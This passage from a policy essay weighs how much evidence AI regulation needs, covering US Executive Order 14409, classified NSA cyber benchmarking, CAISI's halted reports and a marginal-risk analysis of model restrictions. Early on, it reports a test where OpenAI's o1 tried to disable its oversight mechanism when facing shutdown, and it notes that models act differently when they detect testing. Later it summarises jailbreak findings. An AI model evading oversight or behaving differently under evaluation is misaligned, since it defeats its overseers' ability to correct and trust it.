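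Simulation and adversarial testing can supply some of the evidence that theory doesn't, but their results are harder to check for AI than for the climate. A climate model's forecast can be compared with the temperatures that follow, but there are almost no real biological attacks to compare with a simulated one. The California report cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5% of the time when the scenario implied that it was being observed and would be shut down for acting on its goal. This shows that such behaviour is possible under conditions the testers chose, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably don't demonstrate an immediate risk.

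### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". The best models improve markedly from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes longer to collect and major laws usually take years. Officials who act early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which does not recommend either course.

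The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), already described this dilemma and warned that premature measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition added that they might be harmful. The 2025 edition applied the dilemma to the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. If that risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of work in advance, but preparation has drawbacks, and the danger may never materialize.

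Waiting helps only if the evidence will improve with time, and Bengio and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that it will. Developers keep much of what they know confidential. Tests before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards, and models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to behave differently. Companies that spend longer on testing may lose customers to those that don't. Research may solve some of these problems, but confidentiality and commercial pressure could last as long as the incentives behind them.

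In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with additional safeguards. They took this precaution although nobody had shown that the models were dangerous, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The safeguards let them act without keeping the models off the market, an option that is easy to miss when people present the choice as acting or waiting.

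### Disclosure, precaution and prohibition

"Regulation" can mean three different kinds of rule. A disclosure rule requires a developer to share information, such as how well its model finds software flaws. A precaution rule allows a developer to release a model only after taking safeguards, such as blocking requests for attack code or protecting the weights against theft. A prohibition stops the release or bars certain users.

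The distinction between process and substantive regulation doesn't quite capture how burdensome a rule is. Casper and colleagues would have to class a rule requiring elaborate protection of a model's weights as process regulation, because it limits how a developer works, yet it could be far more burdensome than filling in a form. Their argument that process rules impose a light burden works for the disclosures that make up most of their list, but not for every precaution.

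A rough calculation shows why these rules need different amounts of evidence. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *D* the damage it would do if it were, *f* the fraction of that damage a rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. On average, the rule is worth having if

p × f × D > C, or p > C / (f × D)

The following figures are invented, with *D* set at $10 billion.

| Rule | Cost | Share of damage prevented | Probability of danger needed |
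|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose test results | $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Add safeguards | $200 million | 50% | 4% |
| Forbid release | $4 billion | 80% | 50% |

Disclosure prevents little damage by itself, because it helps only when somebody acts on the information, but it imposes so little burden that slight suspicion justifies it. The ban prevents the most damage, but it needs much stronger evidence because it also takes the model away from everyone who would have used it well. Other figures could change the gaps between the rules, or even their order if a precaution were very burdensome.

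The calculation also shows why people who fear an epidemic may support a ban even when others find the evidence thin. If the damage were $100 billion instead of $10 billion, the ban would be worthwhile at a probability of 5%. This is the best argument for acting early, but it is easy to abuse because the size of the damage is itself a guess. Anyone who wants a ban can lower the required probability by assuming a worse catastrophe.

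*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reaches a similar view without the arithmetic. It recommends that assessors justify the evidence they require on the basis of how severe an error could be, whether it could be reversed, and what the alternatives are. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, assessors should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. A duty to report test results is easy to justify whether the model is harmless or dangerous, while a ban is justified only if the model is dangerous. However, reversibility can favour restriction, because officials can lift a ban on an open-weight model but can't undo its release.

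Much of the disagreement with those who want to measure first is about precautions and prohibitions. The seventeen scholars of 2024 asked for strong evidence only before highly committal policies. The twenty people who set out the measure-first view in July 2025, including all three leaders and both lead writers of the California report, want companies to disclose more. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. Both groups could support the same disclosure law and still disagree about how much added risk would justify a mandatory safeguard. The disagreement with David Sacks extends to disclosure itself, which he would leave to the companies.

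### How disclosure can harden into permits

Opponents of mandatory disclosure reply that published test results can help attackers or competitors, and that American companies can challenge compelled statements under the First Amendment. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also mention a New York AI law that let companies decide whether it covered them, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company that disclosed nothing was exempt or breaking the law. A disclosure rule can therefore create work for conscientious companies while revealing little about the others.

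The larger fear is that a duty to inform the government will turn into an approval requirement, because officials who see every model before release may start to expect developers to wait for their permission. Casper and colleagues answer that disclosure leads to restrictions only if the information persuades people that restrictions are needed, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about what it consumes.

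Events in 2026 support the fear more than the answer to it. By May, all five leading American developers had voluntary testing agreements with the government, and the White House was reportedly considering a mandatory review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, within days of the public release of Anthropic's Fable 5, the Commerce Department cited reports that users could get around the model's safeguards and ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using it. Mondaq's *License To Model* reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and responded by disabling access. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) reports that two models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days and calls for the middle ground that precautions occupy.

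Executive Order 14409, signed the same month, states that it provides no authority for mandatory licensing, but Mondaq points out that the threat of immediate export controls backs its voluntary framework. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the framework a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

It is less clear that disclosure was to blame. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the testing centre seems to have examined Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but that the evaluations had little influence on the decision. If so, the restriction fits neither Casper and colleagues' expectation that test results would persuade officials to act nor their opponents' fear that testing would lead to restrictions. The government already had the power to restrict exports and could have used it without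 any agreement on testing.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) accepts security reviews before release but worries that a process built on White House discretion will "harden into the permanent structure" of AI governance. She wants the government to publish the thresholds that trigger a review and set firm time limits, while keeping sensitive test methods classified. Developers could then tell whether a model was subject to review and how long the review could last. Export rules for encryption long used public thresholds of this kind, which limited the length of the keys that protect a message.

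## The case for classified assessment by security agencies

When a testing body publishes what a dangerous model can do, attackers can read the results. People who want security agencies to assess AI models in secret start from this problem. They accept that decisions need evidence, but think much of the best evidence is already secret or would do harm if it became public.

### Reasons for secrecy

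The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Suppose it learns that a foreign hacking unit can get into a water company's office computers but keeps failing to reach the pumps. Testers could then check whether a new model helps with that step, which public testers wouldn't know to try. Officials would learn much more from that test than from a general hacking score. Intelligence also helps officials estimate how many groups are attempting attacks. If twenty groups are trying to attack water companies rather than two, a model that raises each group's chance of success by the same amount adds ten times as much harm.

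Publication can also help attackers. If a report showed that a certain model reliably finds flaws in one brand of pump controller, criminals would learn which model to use and which pumps to attack, perhaps before the manufacturer had fixed the flaws. Publishing the questions from a held-out test would spoil the test. A developer who knew the exact threshold for government review could aim just below it.

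Security agencies can move quickly because they already have cleared staff and secure computers. President Trump gave them 60 days to set up the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, and a White House official said they met the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By comparison, NIST's public comment period on its draft uplift guidance lasts 90 days. But NIST learns about its mistakes from those comments, and the security agencies have not given the public a chance to comment.

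Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the real use of the tests is to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for both cyber attack and defence, and officials would want to keep it private anyway. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that a model has found, while everyone who runs the software would want it fixed. Trump's order partly deals with this by creating a Treasury-led clearinghouse to confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. However, the Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury did not specifically request money for it in the 2027 budget.

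The main argument for publication is that outsiders can't check a secret finding. Suppose a classified test covers 100 models, ten of which are truly dangerous. It catches eight of the ten but also wrongly flags 10% of the 90 harmless models, which makes nine. The share of flagged models that are dangerous is then

8 / (8 + 9) ≈ 47%

An official who restricted every flagged model would be wrong more often than right. These figures are invented, but the real ones would matter in the same way. Nobody outside the agency can calculate them unless it publishes its error rates. The agency's own staff may not know those rates, because measuring them requires an independent way to tell which models are dangerous. Outside research is one of the few available.

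The public learns little from an unexplained conclusion. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the White House repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the codes that protect messages and payments. The assessment may well be right, but its wording would also fit a weakness that criminals could exploit in two years, or one that exposed only a few banks. It is therefore of little use to an engineer deciding whether to replace a bank's encryption this year.

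### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 of the text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until 1 August to design the testing scheme. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

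The order required the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The benchmark might consist of a hundred programs with hidden flaws, and a model might qualify if it produced working attacks on sixty of them. The order doesn't give a number or list the abilities that count, so a developer can't tell from the text whether its next model will qualify.

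The NSA director makes the "determination", in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others, but it is not entirely clear what the determination covers. In the order, the sentence giving the director this role follows one about where the threshold should lie, so on a narrow reading the director only sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the broader view that the director also makes the final decision on each model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, reads the order the same way, complaining in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

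Developers can choose whether to take part in the rest of the scheme. They can ask the government whether a model they are still building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. A developer that planned to give a model to selected banks and hospitals on 1 March 2027 could give the government access from 30 January. The public might get the model weeks after the partners do, since the order sets no interval between the two releases. The order also attaches no consequence to the government's findings, so if testers discovered on the thirtieth day that the model could shut down a power grid, the order would give them no power to stop the release.

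Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out mandatory licensing, "preclearance" and permits. One reason for the clause is legal. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software-security company, calls voluntary review "the legal ceiling" for a president acting without Congress, because existing national-security laws provide no obvious basis for forcing companies to submit models (quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*).

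But the clause limits only Section 3. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, such as the export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly classified its model can't sue under the order.

### NSPM-11 and the unpublished framework

Three days after the order, Trump issued a companion directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on the government's own use of AI. Its main purpose is to get advanced models to soldiers and intelligence officers faster, and it replaces a memorandum from the previous administration. It also expands classified assessment. The director of national intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing information about foreign AI. The NSA and several departments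 must offer willing companies partnerships that can include intelligence about threats, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. The memorandum is not addressed to the secretary of commerce.

Trump's memorandum required a classified annex by 3 September. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence director had to submit standard methods for testing AI in national-security work, "at appropriate classification levels", to two White House officials. Those officials would review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so at least some might be published.

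He made no such provision for the framework that the agencies designed under the order. When they finished it in early August, the White House declined to disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor adds that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that it would cover only American developers' most advanced products. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models," but did not say which companies were taking part (Defense One, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

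By 10 September the White House had still not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A week earlier, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) had reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism of the framework from the group Protect Democracy, amid allegations that the administration could use it to hide corruption. The secrecy makes the allegations difficult to disprove, though it doesn't show that they are true. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model. The December meeting with companies that had signed the White House Accord, a voluntary safety pact, produced dates for internal controls and outside auditors at those companies, which are separate from the NSA's threshold.

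### What happened at CAISI

CAISI could already test models in secret under the agreements with developers that NIST announced in May, so cyber assessment didn't have to move to the security agencies to keep sensitive details from attackers. The move gave the work to people who tend to publish less.

In April the White House asked CAISI's director, Collin Burns, to resign after four days in the job. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a June Wall Street Journal report. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security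 Tests*. White House officials then told CAISI to take the announcement down, people familiar with the matter told the Journal.

The same report contains the first account of the halt in publication. In the week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. Internal testing continued. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing and resented Cairncross's growing influence, so the halt may have been partly about who would control testing. All this comes from unnamed sources, and a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together, but didn't explain why CAISI's reports had to stop.

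Objections came from both parties. The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He praised the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". His example was CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, work that helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Publishing a weakness can help an attacker, but it can also stop a hospital from installing the software.

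Fall resigned in July, the third head of the testing centre to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, that month. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the Kimi assessment in a letter to the commerce secretary on 13 August. He complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study them and publish evaluations as appropriate. He also asked the secretary to explain the changes of director, the removal of documents on the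 company agreements and the block on reports, and requested answers by 1 September.

In a letter dated 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration nine questions about its security reviews of AI models. They supported such reviews but wanted to know the standards, the legal authority and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak (a trick that gets past a model's safeguards) from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. The government had restricted Anthropic's models over an undisclosed concern that it later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. A jailbreak that the company can block in a few days is a much weaker reason to withdraw a model than a dangerous capability that no safeguard can contain.

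The Associated Press relied on two former officials for its 8 November story that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money, which it badly needs. The Associated Press does not report that anyone has altered a finding, and the White House didn't answer its specific questions. But the public would be unlikely to notice an altered finding while the centre publishes so few of its reports.

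Work on test methods, such as NIST's draft guidance on uplift studies, has continued in public. Outsiders can therefore comment on how the government thinks evaluators should test models, even when they can't see a particular model's results.

### One agency sets the standard and applies it

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, no expert outside the process can catch it. The federation's proposal, by Mingyan Liu, would bring in outside assessors without making the tests public. The Pentagon would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres, which non-profits and universities run under government contracts. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Both already have secure facilities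 and experience with AI and cybersecurity, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers.

Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost but considers both manageable. Her proposal would probably catch technical errors, such as a badly marked test. It would be less effective against errors of judgement, because the research centres depend on the Pentagon for contracts and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A centre might hesitate to tell an important customer that the customer had set the threshold in the wrong place.

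The Congressional Research Service is more concerned that the scheme could miss risks, because major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find them. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a nerve agent would not qualify. CAISI's mandate still includes biological and chemical weapons, but the centre also depends on voluntary cooperation. The research service also warns that if the government collects sensitive details about many models in one place through testing, that place becomes a target for spies.

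The administration has answered calls for compulsory testing by saying that it prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. The vice president praised this policy on 29 September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump's order likewise attributes the country's lead in AI to its refusal to burden companies with too many rules. This explains why the scheme is voluntary, but not why the threshold must be secret. A voluntary scheme can have public criteria, and companies might be more willing to join if they knew what it involved.

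Semafor's columnist offers a defence that the White House hasn't used. He thinks the government has little to hide because the science of testing models is so young. If he is right, publishing the framework would do little harm. It would also let officials in other agencies see how far they can rely on a classified score before they restrict a model because of it.

### Civilian agencies withhold findings too

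Giving the work back to a civilian body wouldn't guarantee publication. In October 2024, NIST and the AI safety company Humane Intelligence had about 40 researchers attack several AI systems for two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways around the safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups if someone asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers finished a report, but NIST never published it.

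Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld the study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies had also been "very difficult" to release under President Biden. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays WIRED's reporting, says NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the motive remains unconfirmed.

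A careful agency might reasonably withhold a list of 139 working attacks until the companies had fixed the flaws. But participants also found that some categories in NIST's own risk framework were too vague to use, and publishing that finding would have helped people design tests without helping attackers. By withholding the whole report, NIST kept that finding from the evaluators who needed it. NIST's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing either, according to the Congressional Research Service.

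### What officials could publish

Much of the secrecy in the current scheme protects information that would be of little use to attackers. De Mooy suggests publishing annual figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and giving prompt notice, with reasons, whenever a review leads to a restriction. Such a notice would tell attackers that a model worries the government, but they would learn that anyway when the model disappeared from the market.

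Officials could also describe their methods without revealing the test's contents. They could say that the benchmark uses working software with hidden flaws, that the model can run programs and retry, and how much computing time it gets. Other researchers could then judge whether the testers had tried hard enough to get the model's best performance. The specific programs and flaws would stay secret, as would any intelligence that led the testers to choose them.

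Error rates are harder, because someone first has to measure them. To do that, an agency could run the classified benchmark on older models that anyone can download, then publish the scores. Attackers would learn little, because they can already experiment with such models. Independent researchers could test the same models and see whether their results agree with the benchmark's. If the NSA's benchmark rated a model as a serious threat but several outside teams couldn't get it to attack anything, either the benchmark was wrong or the teams were using the model badly, and both sides would have a reason to find out which.

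For new models, officials can often publish a summary finding without the dangerous details. Users learned from the Kimi K3 assessment that the safeguards failed to prevent attempted cyberattacks. That helps a company choose a model without giving anyone a working attack. If even a summary would reveal an unrepaired flaw, officials can wait to publish it until the developer has fixed the flaw. The five senators similarly asked for an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

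The criteria for trusted partners are probably the easiest to publish. According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had early access to advanced models in August under criteria that nobody outside the process had seen. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital could then find out whether it qualifies to use a new model to search its billing software for flaws before criminals get the same model. If it doesn't qualify, it could find out what it would have to change.

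## What a security decision needs to know

The harm a model adds depends on the number of attempts, the rise in the chance of success and the damage per success. To calculate that rise, an official needs the chance both without and with the model, which makes four figures in all. If *N* is the number of attempts a year, *p₀* and *p₁* are the chances of success without the model and with it, and *L* is the loss from each success, the added harm in an average year is

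N × (p₁ − p₀) × L

Capability tests bear only on p₁ and, when testers compare several models, on p₀.

### Who could measure each quantity

Counting attempts requires a definition of an attempt. A gang that tries to break into fifty hospitals and gets into one has made either one attempt, which succeeded, or fifty, of which 2% succeeded. Either definition works if all the terms use the same one. Police and intelligence agencies can count attempts by groups they watch, hospitals can report the break-ins they notice, and AI developers can look for customers who ask for attack code. But hardly anybody sees the would-be poisoner who gives up after a week or the hacker who runs a downloaded model at home. Officials therefore have partial data on N for cyberattacks but mostly have to assume it for biological attacks.

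A cheap model could also raise N. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model, though each would probably get less far.

An uplift trial estimates p₀ from the group without the model and p₁ from the group with it, but usually for only a few of an attack's many steps. Suppose an attack has five independent steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1%. A model that raises the chance at one step to 75% raises the chance for the whole attack to about 4.7%. A trial of that step would find an uplift of 25 percentage points, but the attack's chance of success would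 rise by only 1.6 points. If no supplier will sell the attacker the ingredients, the model's help with that step doesn't make the attack any more likely to succeed.

Simulated attacks cover more steps, but their success rates aren't p₁ either. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed an attack on a mock corporate network in one of ten attempts. The testers had given it a way into the network and built a route through it, and no defenders were watching. A gang attacking a real company would lack those advantages, but it would have people who could help when the model got stuck.

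Past attacks and epidemics provide figures for L, but an average can mislead when a few events cause most of the damage. If nine attacks cost $10 million each and a tenth costs $10 billion, the average is about $1 billion, a hundred times the typical loss. An official who had seen only the first nine would estimate L at $10 million.

When there are no records, governments can ask experts. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes a study in which 64 experts assessed AI threats to Australia over five years. One threat was that AI would give more people dangerous capabilities, such as building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack. The experts thought this had a 40–50% chance of causing more than nine deaths or $20 million in economic costs. If it did, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year.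 Their probability combines the number of attempts with the chance that each succeeds, and covers several kinds of attack. It also doesn't show how much of the danger would remain if one new model stayed off the market, so an official couldn't use it alone to decide whether to restrict that model.

### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented. Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a new model multiplies that chance by 1.5. Then p₁ is 3%, and the model adds

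10 × (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.1

successful attacks a year, or one a decade on average. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the added harm averages $100 million a year. With one attempt a year the model adds 0.01 successes, and with a hundred it adds 1. Other multipliers give these extra successes per year:

| Attempts a year | × 1 | × 1.5 | × 2 | × 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
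| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With ten attempts, replacing a useless model with one that multiplies the chance of success by 2.5 raises the result only from 0 to 0.3. With the multiplier fixed at 1.5, increasing the number of attempts, N, from one to a hundred raises the result from 0.01 to 1. A more precise capability test won't help officials much if they have no idea where N lies in that range.

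The number of attempts matters more here only because the example gives it a wider range. Doubling N has the same effect in the formula as doubling p₁ − p₀. A test can be enough to settle the question if it shows that the model doesn't help, because the first column is zero however many people try. That is a good reason to test early. Officials need the other figures once a test finds some uplift, or if they think the model will attract new attackers.

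The multiplier also means little without p₀, the chance of success without the model. If p₀ were 0.1% instead of 2%, a multiplier of 1.5 would add only 0.005 successes a year at ten attempts a year. If p₀ were 20%, the same multiplier would add one success a year. A finding that a model makes people "50% more likely to succeed" could therefore mean that the danger is negligible or that it is serious.

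For common crimes, officials can avoid part of this problem, because N × p₀ is the number of attacks that succeed each year without the model. If 40 ransomware attacks on hospitals succeed each year and a model makes success 1.5 times as likely, the model adds 20 successful attacks a year, however many attempts failed. Officials can't do this for man-made epidemics, because there are too few cases to estimate a reliable rate.

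A fuller calculation also includes the model's effect on the number of attempts. If the model raises attempts from ten to fifteen, the expected successes rise from 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 to 15 × 0.03 = 0.45, so the model adds 0.25 instead of 0.1. More than half of that increase comes from people who would not otherwise have tried.

Officials should also do this calculation separately for different attackers. If a foreign intelligence service makes two attempts a year and its chance of success on each rises from 20% to 25%, the expected number of successes rises by 0.1 a year. The increase is the same if novices make 200 attempts a year and their chance rises from 0.1% to 0.15%. Officials would learn nothing about the intelligence service from a trial with novices, yet the service would probably do far more damage when it succeeded.

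### Why p₀ must include other models

The decision depends on marginal risk, so p₀ is the chance of success with the next best tool, which may well be another model. If a downloadable model already raises the chance of success in the example from 2% to 2.8%, keeping the new model off the market prevents 0.02 successful attacks a year instead of 0.1.

Downloadable models can already do serious damage. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, includes an example from October 2026. GLM-5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers who can use GLM-5.3 this way don't need an American model.

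A criminal may do better with an unguarded model that is a few months behind than with a well-guarded one released today. UK AISI got around DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks. Anyone running such a model on their own computer can also remove its refusals. If the older model is more useful to a criminal, restricting the newer one does not lower that criminal's chance of success.

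A security decision also needs to account for American competitors, because an order that covers one company, like the June order against Anthropic, does little for security if attackers can get similar help from another. CAISI tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards turned off. Mythos Preview scored 57% on a benchmark for building attacks, against 41% for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 did better on a different set of hacking challenges, by 71% to 66%.

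### How far open and Chinese models trail

If no equally good model is available yet, the benefit of a restriction depends on how soon one will be. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In July, UK AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months, for cyber capabilities only. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts China "roughly seven to eight months behind the U.S. frontier" but gives no method for that figure.

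Epoch AI's estimate comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. They used a lenient test for catching up. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and an open model passed if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required a higher main score, the average lag would have been six months. They add that even this method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

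In UK AISI's own cyber tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 separate tasks as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next machine or because it couldn't keep to a long plan. The lag had been six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have narrowed.

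Private tests can considerably change estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its V4 Pro was level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using a set of benchmarks that included non-public ones. CAISI had committed to the set in advance, so it couldn't pick the tests on which the Chinese model did badly. A similar comparison, *How far behind are open models*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

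A single model can lag by different amounts depending on the test. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall, level with a model from December 2025, but only four months behind on cyber. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculated a lag of 3.4 months from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched an American model from March. But the best closed model had already reached 60 on that index.

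The IAPS figure is close to CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it is about Chinese models rather than open-weight models. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, and some American companies release open-weight models.

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI on 16 October 2026, is that open models lag by six to seven months on cyber, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because Epoch AI and UK AISI use different tests. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety and security controls. The headline's description of the model as "nearly as good" is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate.

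A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the frontier moves. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an internal estimate from February 2026 had the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, if the lag is *m* months, the leading model can complete tasks longer by a factor of

2^(m / 4.7)

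which is about 1.8 for a lag of four months and 2.8 for seven. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the trend, so the factor may now be larger. A lag can also conceal a difference in kind. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 of them on average.

### What the lag means for a restriction

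Which lag matters depends on whom the restriction is supposed to stop. Officials worried about criminal gangs need to know how far open-weight models lag, because gangs can use any model they can download. If the worry is China's armed forces, officials need to know the lag of the best Chinese model, even if its developer hasn't released it, and public benchmarks can't measure that. Rosen and Covino want the intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power, models and research, and to connect warning signs to responses such as stricter export controls.

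Suppose a restriction stops all misuse of the illustrative model, which adds 0.1 successful attacks a year, until an equally good open model appears. With a lag of four months, the restriction prevents 0.1 × 4/12, or about 0.03 attacks. With a lag of eight months, it prevents about 0.07. Officials would need to restrict about 30 such models to prevent one attack if the lag were four months, and 15 if it were eight. If there were a hundred attempts a year instead of ten, those figures would fall to 3 and 1.5. In this example, uncertainty about the lag changes the number of models they would need to restrict by a factor of two, while uncertainty about the number of attempts changes it by a factor of ten.

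If Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month gap is right, restricting a general-purpose American model would do little against criminals after that, while lawful users would still be without it. UK AISI, which estimates a gap of four to seven months, describes it as time for defenders with access to the strongest closed models to prepare. That supports using a restriction to stage the release, so that trusted defenders get the model first, but this helps only if they can repair their software in time.

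The seven to eight months in the IAPS memo would give a restriction aimed at China longer to work, provided nobody stole the model. A thief who copied its weights would have the same capabilities immediately. Rosen and Covino's first recommendation is therefore to protect the weights. They also recommend better cyber defences because they think China will eventually reach the same level.

A government that restricted every new frontier model would gain more than these single cases suggest, because attackers would never have access to the newest models. However, the restrictions would also keep lawful users behind the newest models by the same lag.

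### What federal agencies have estimated

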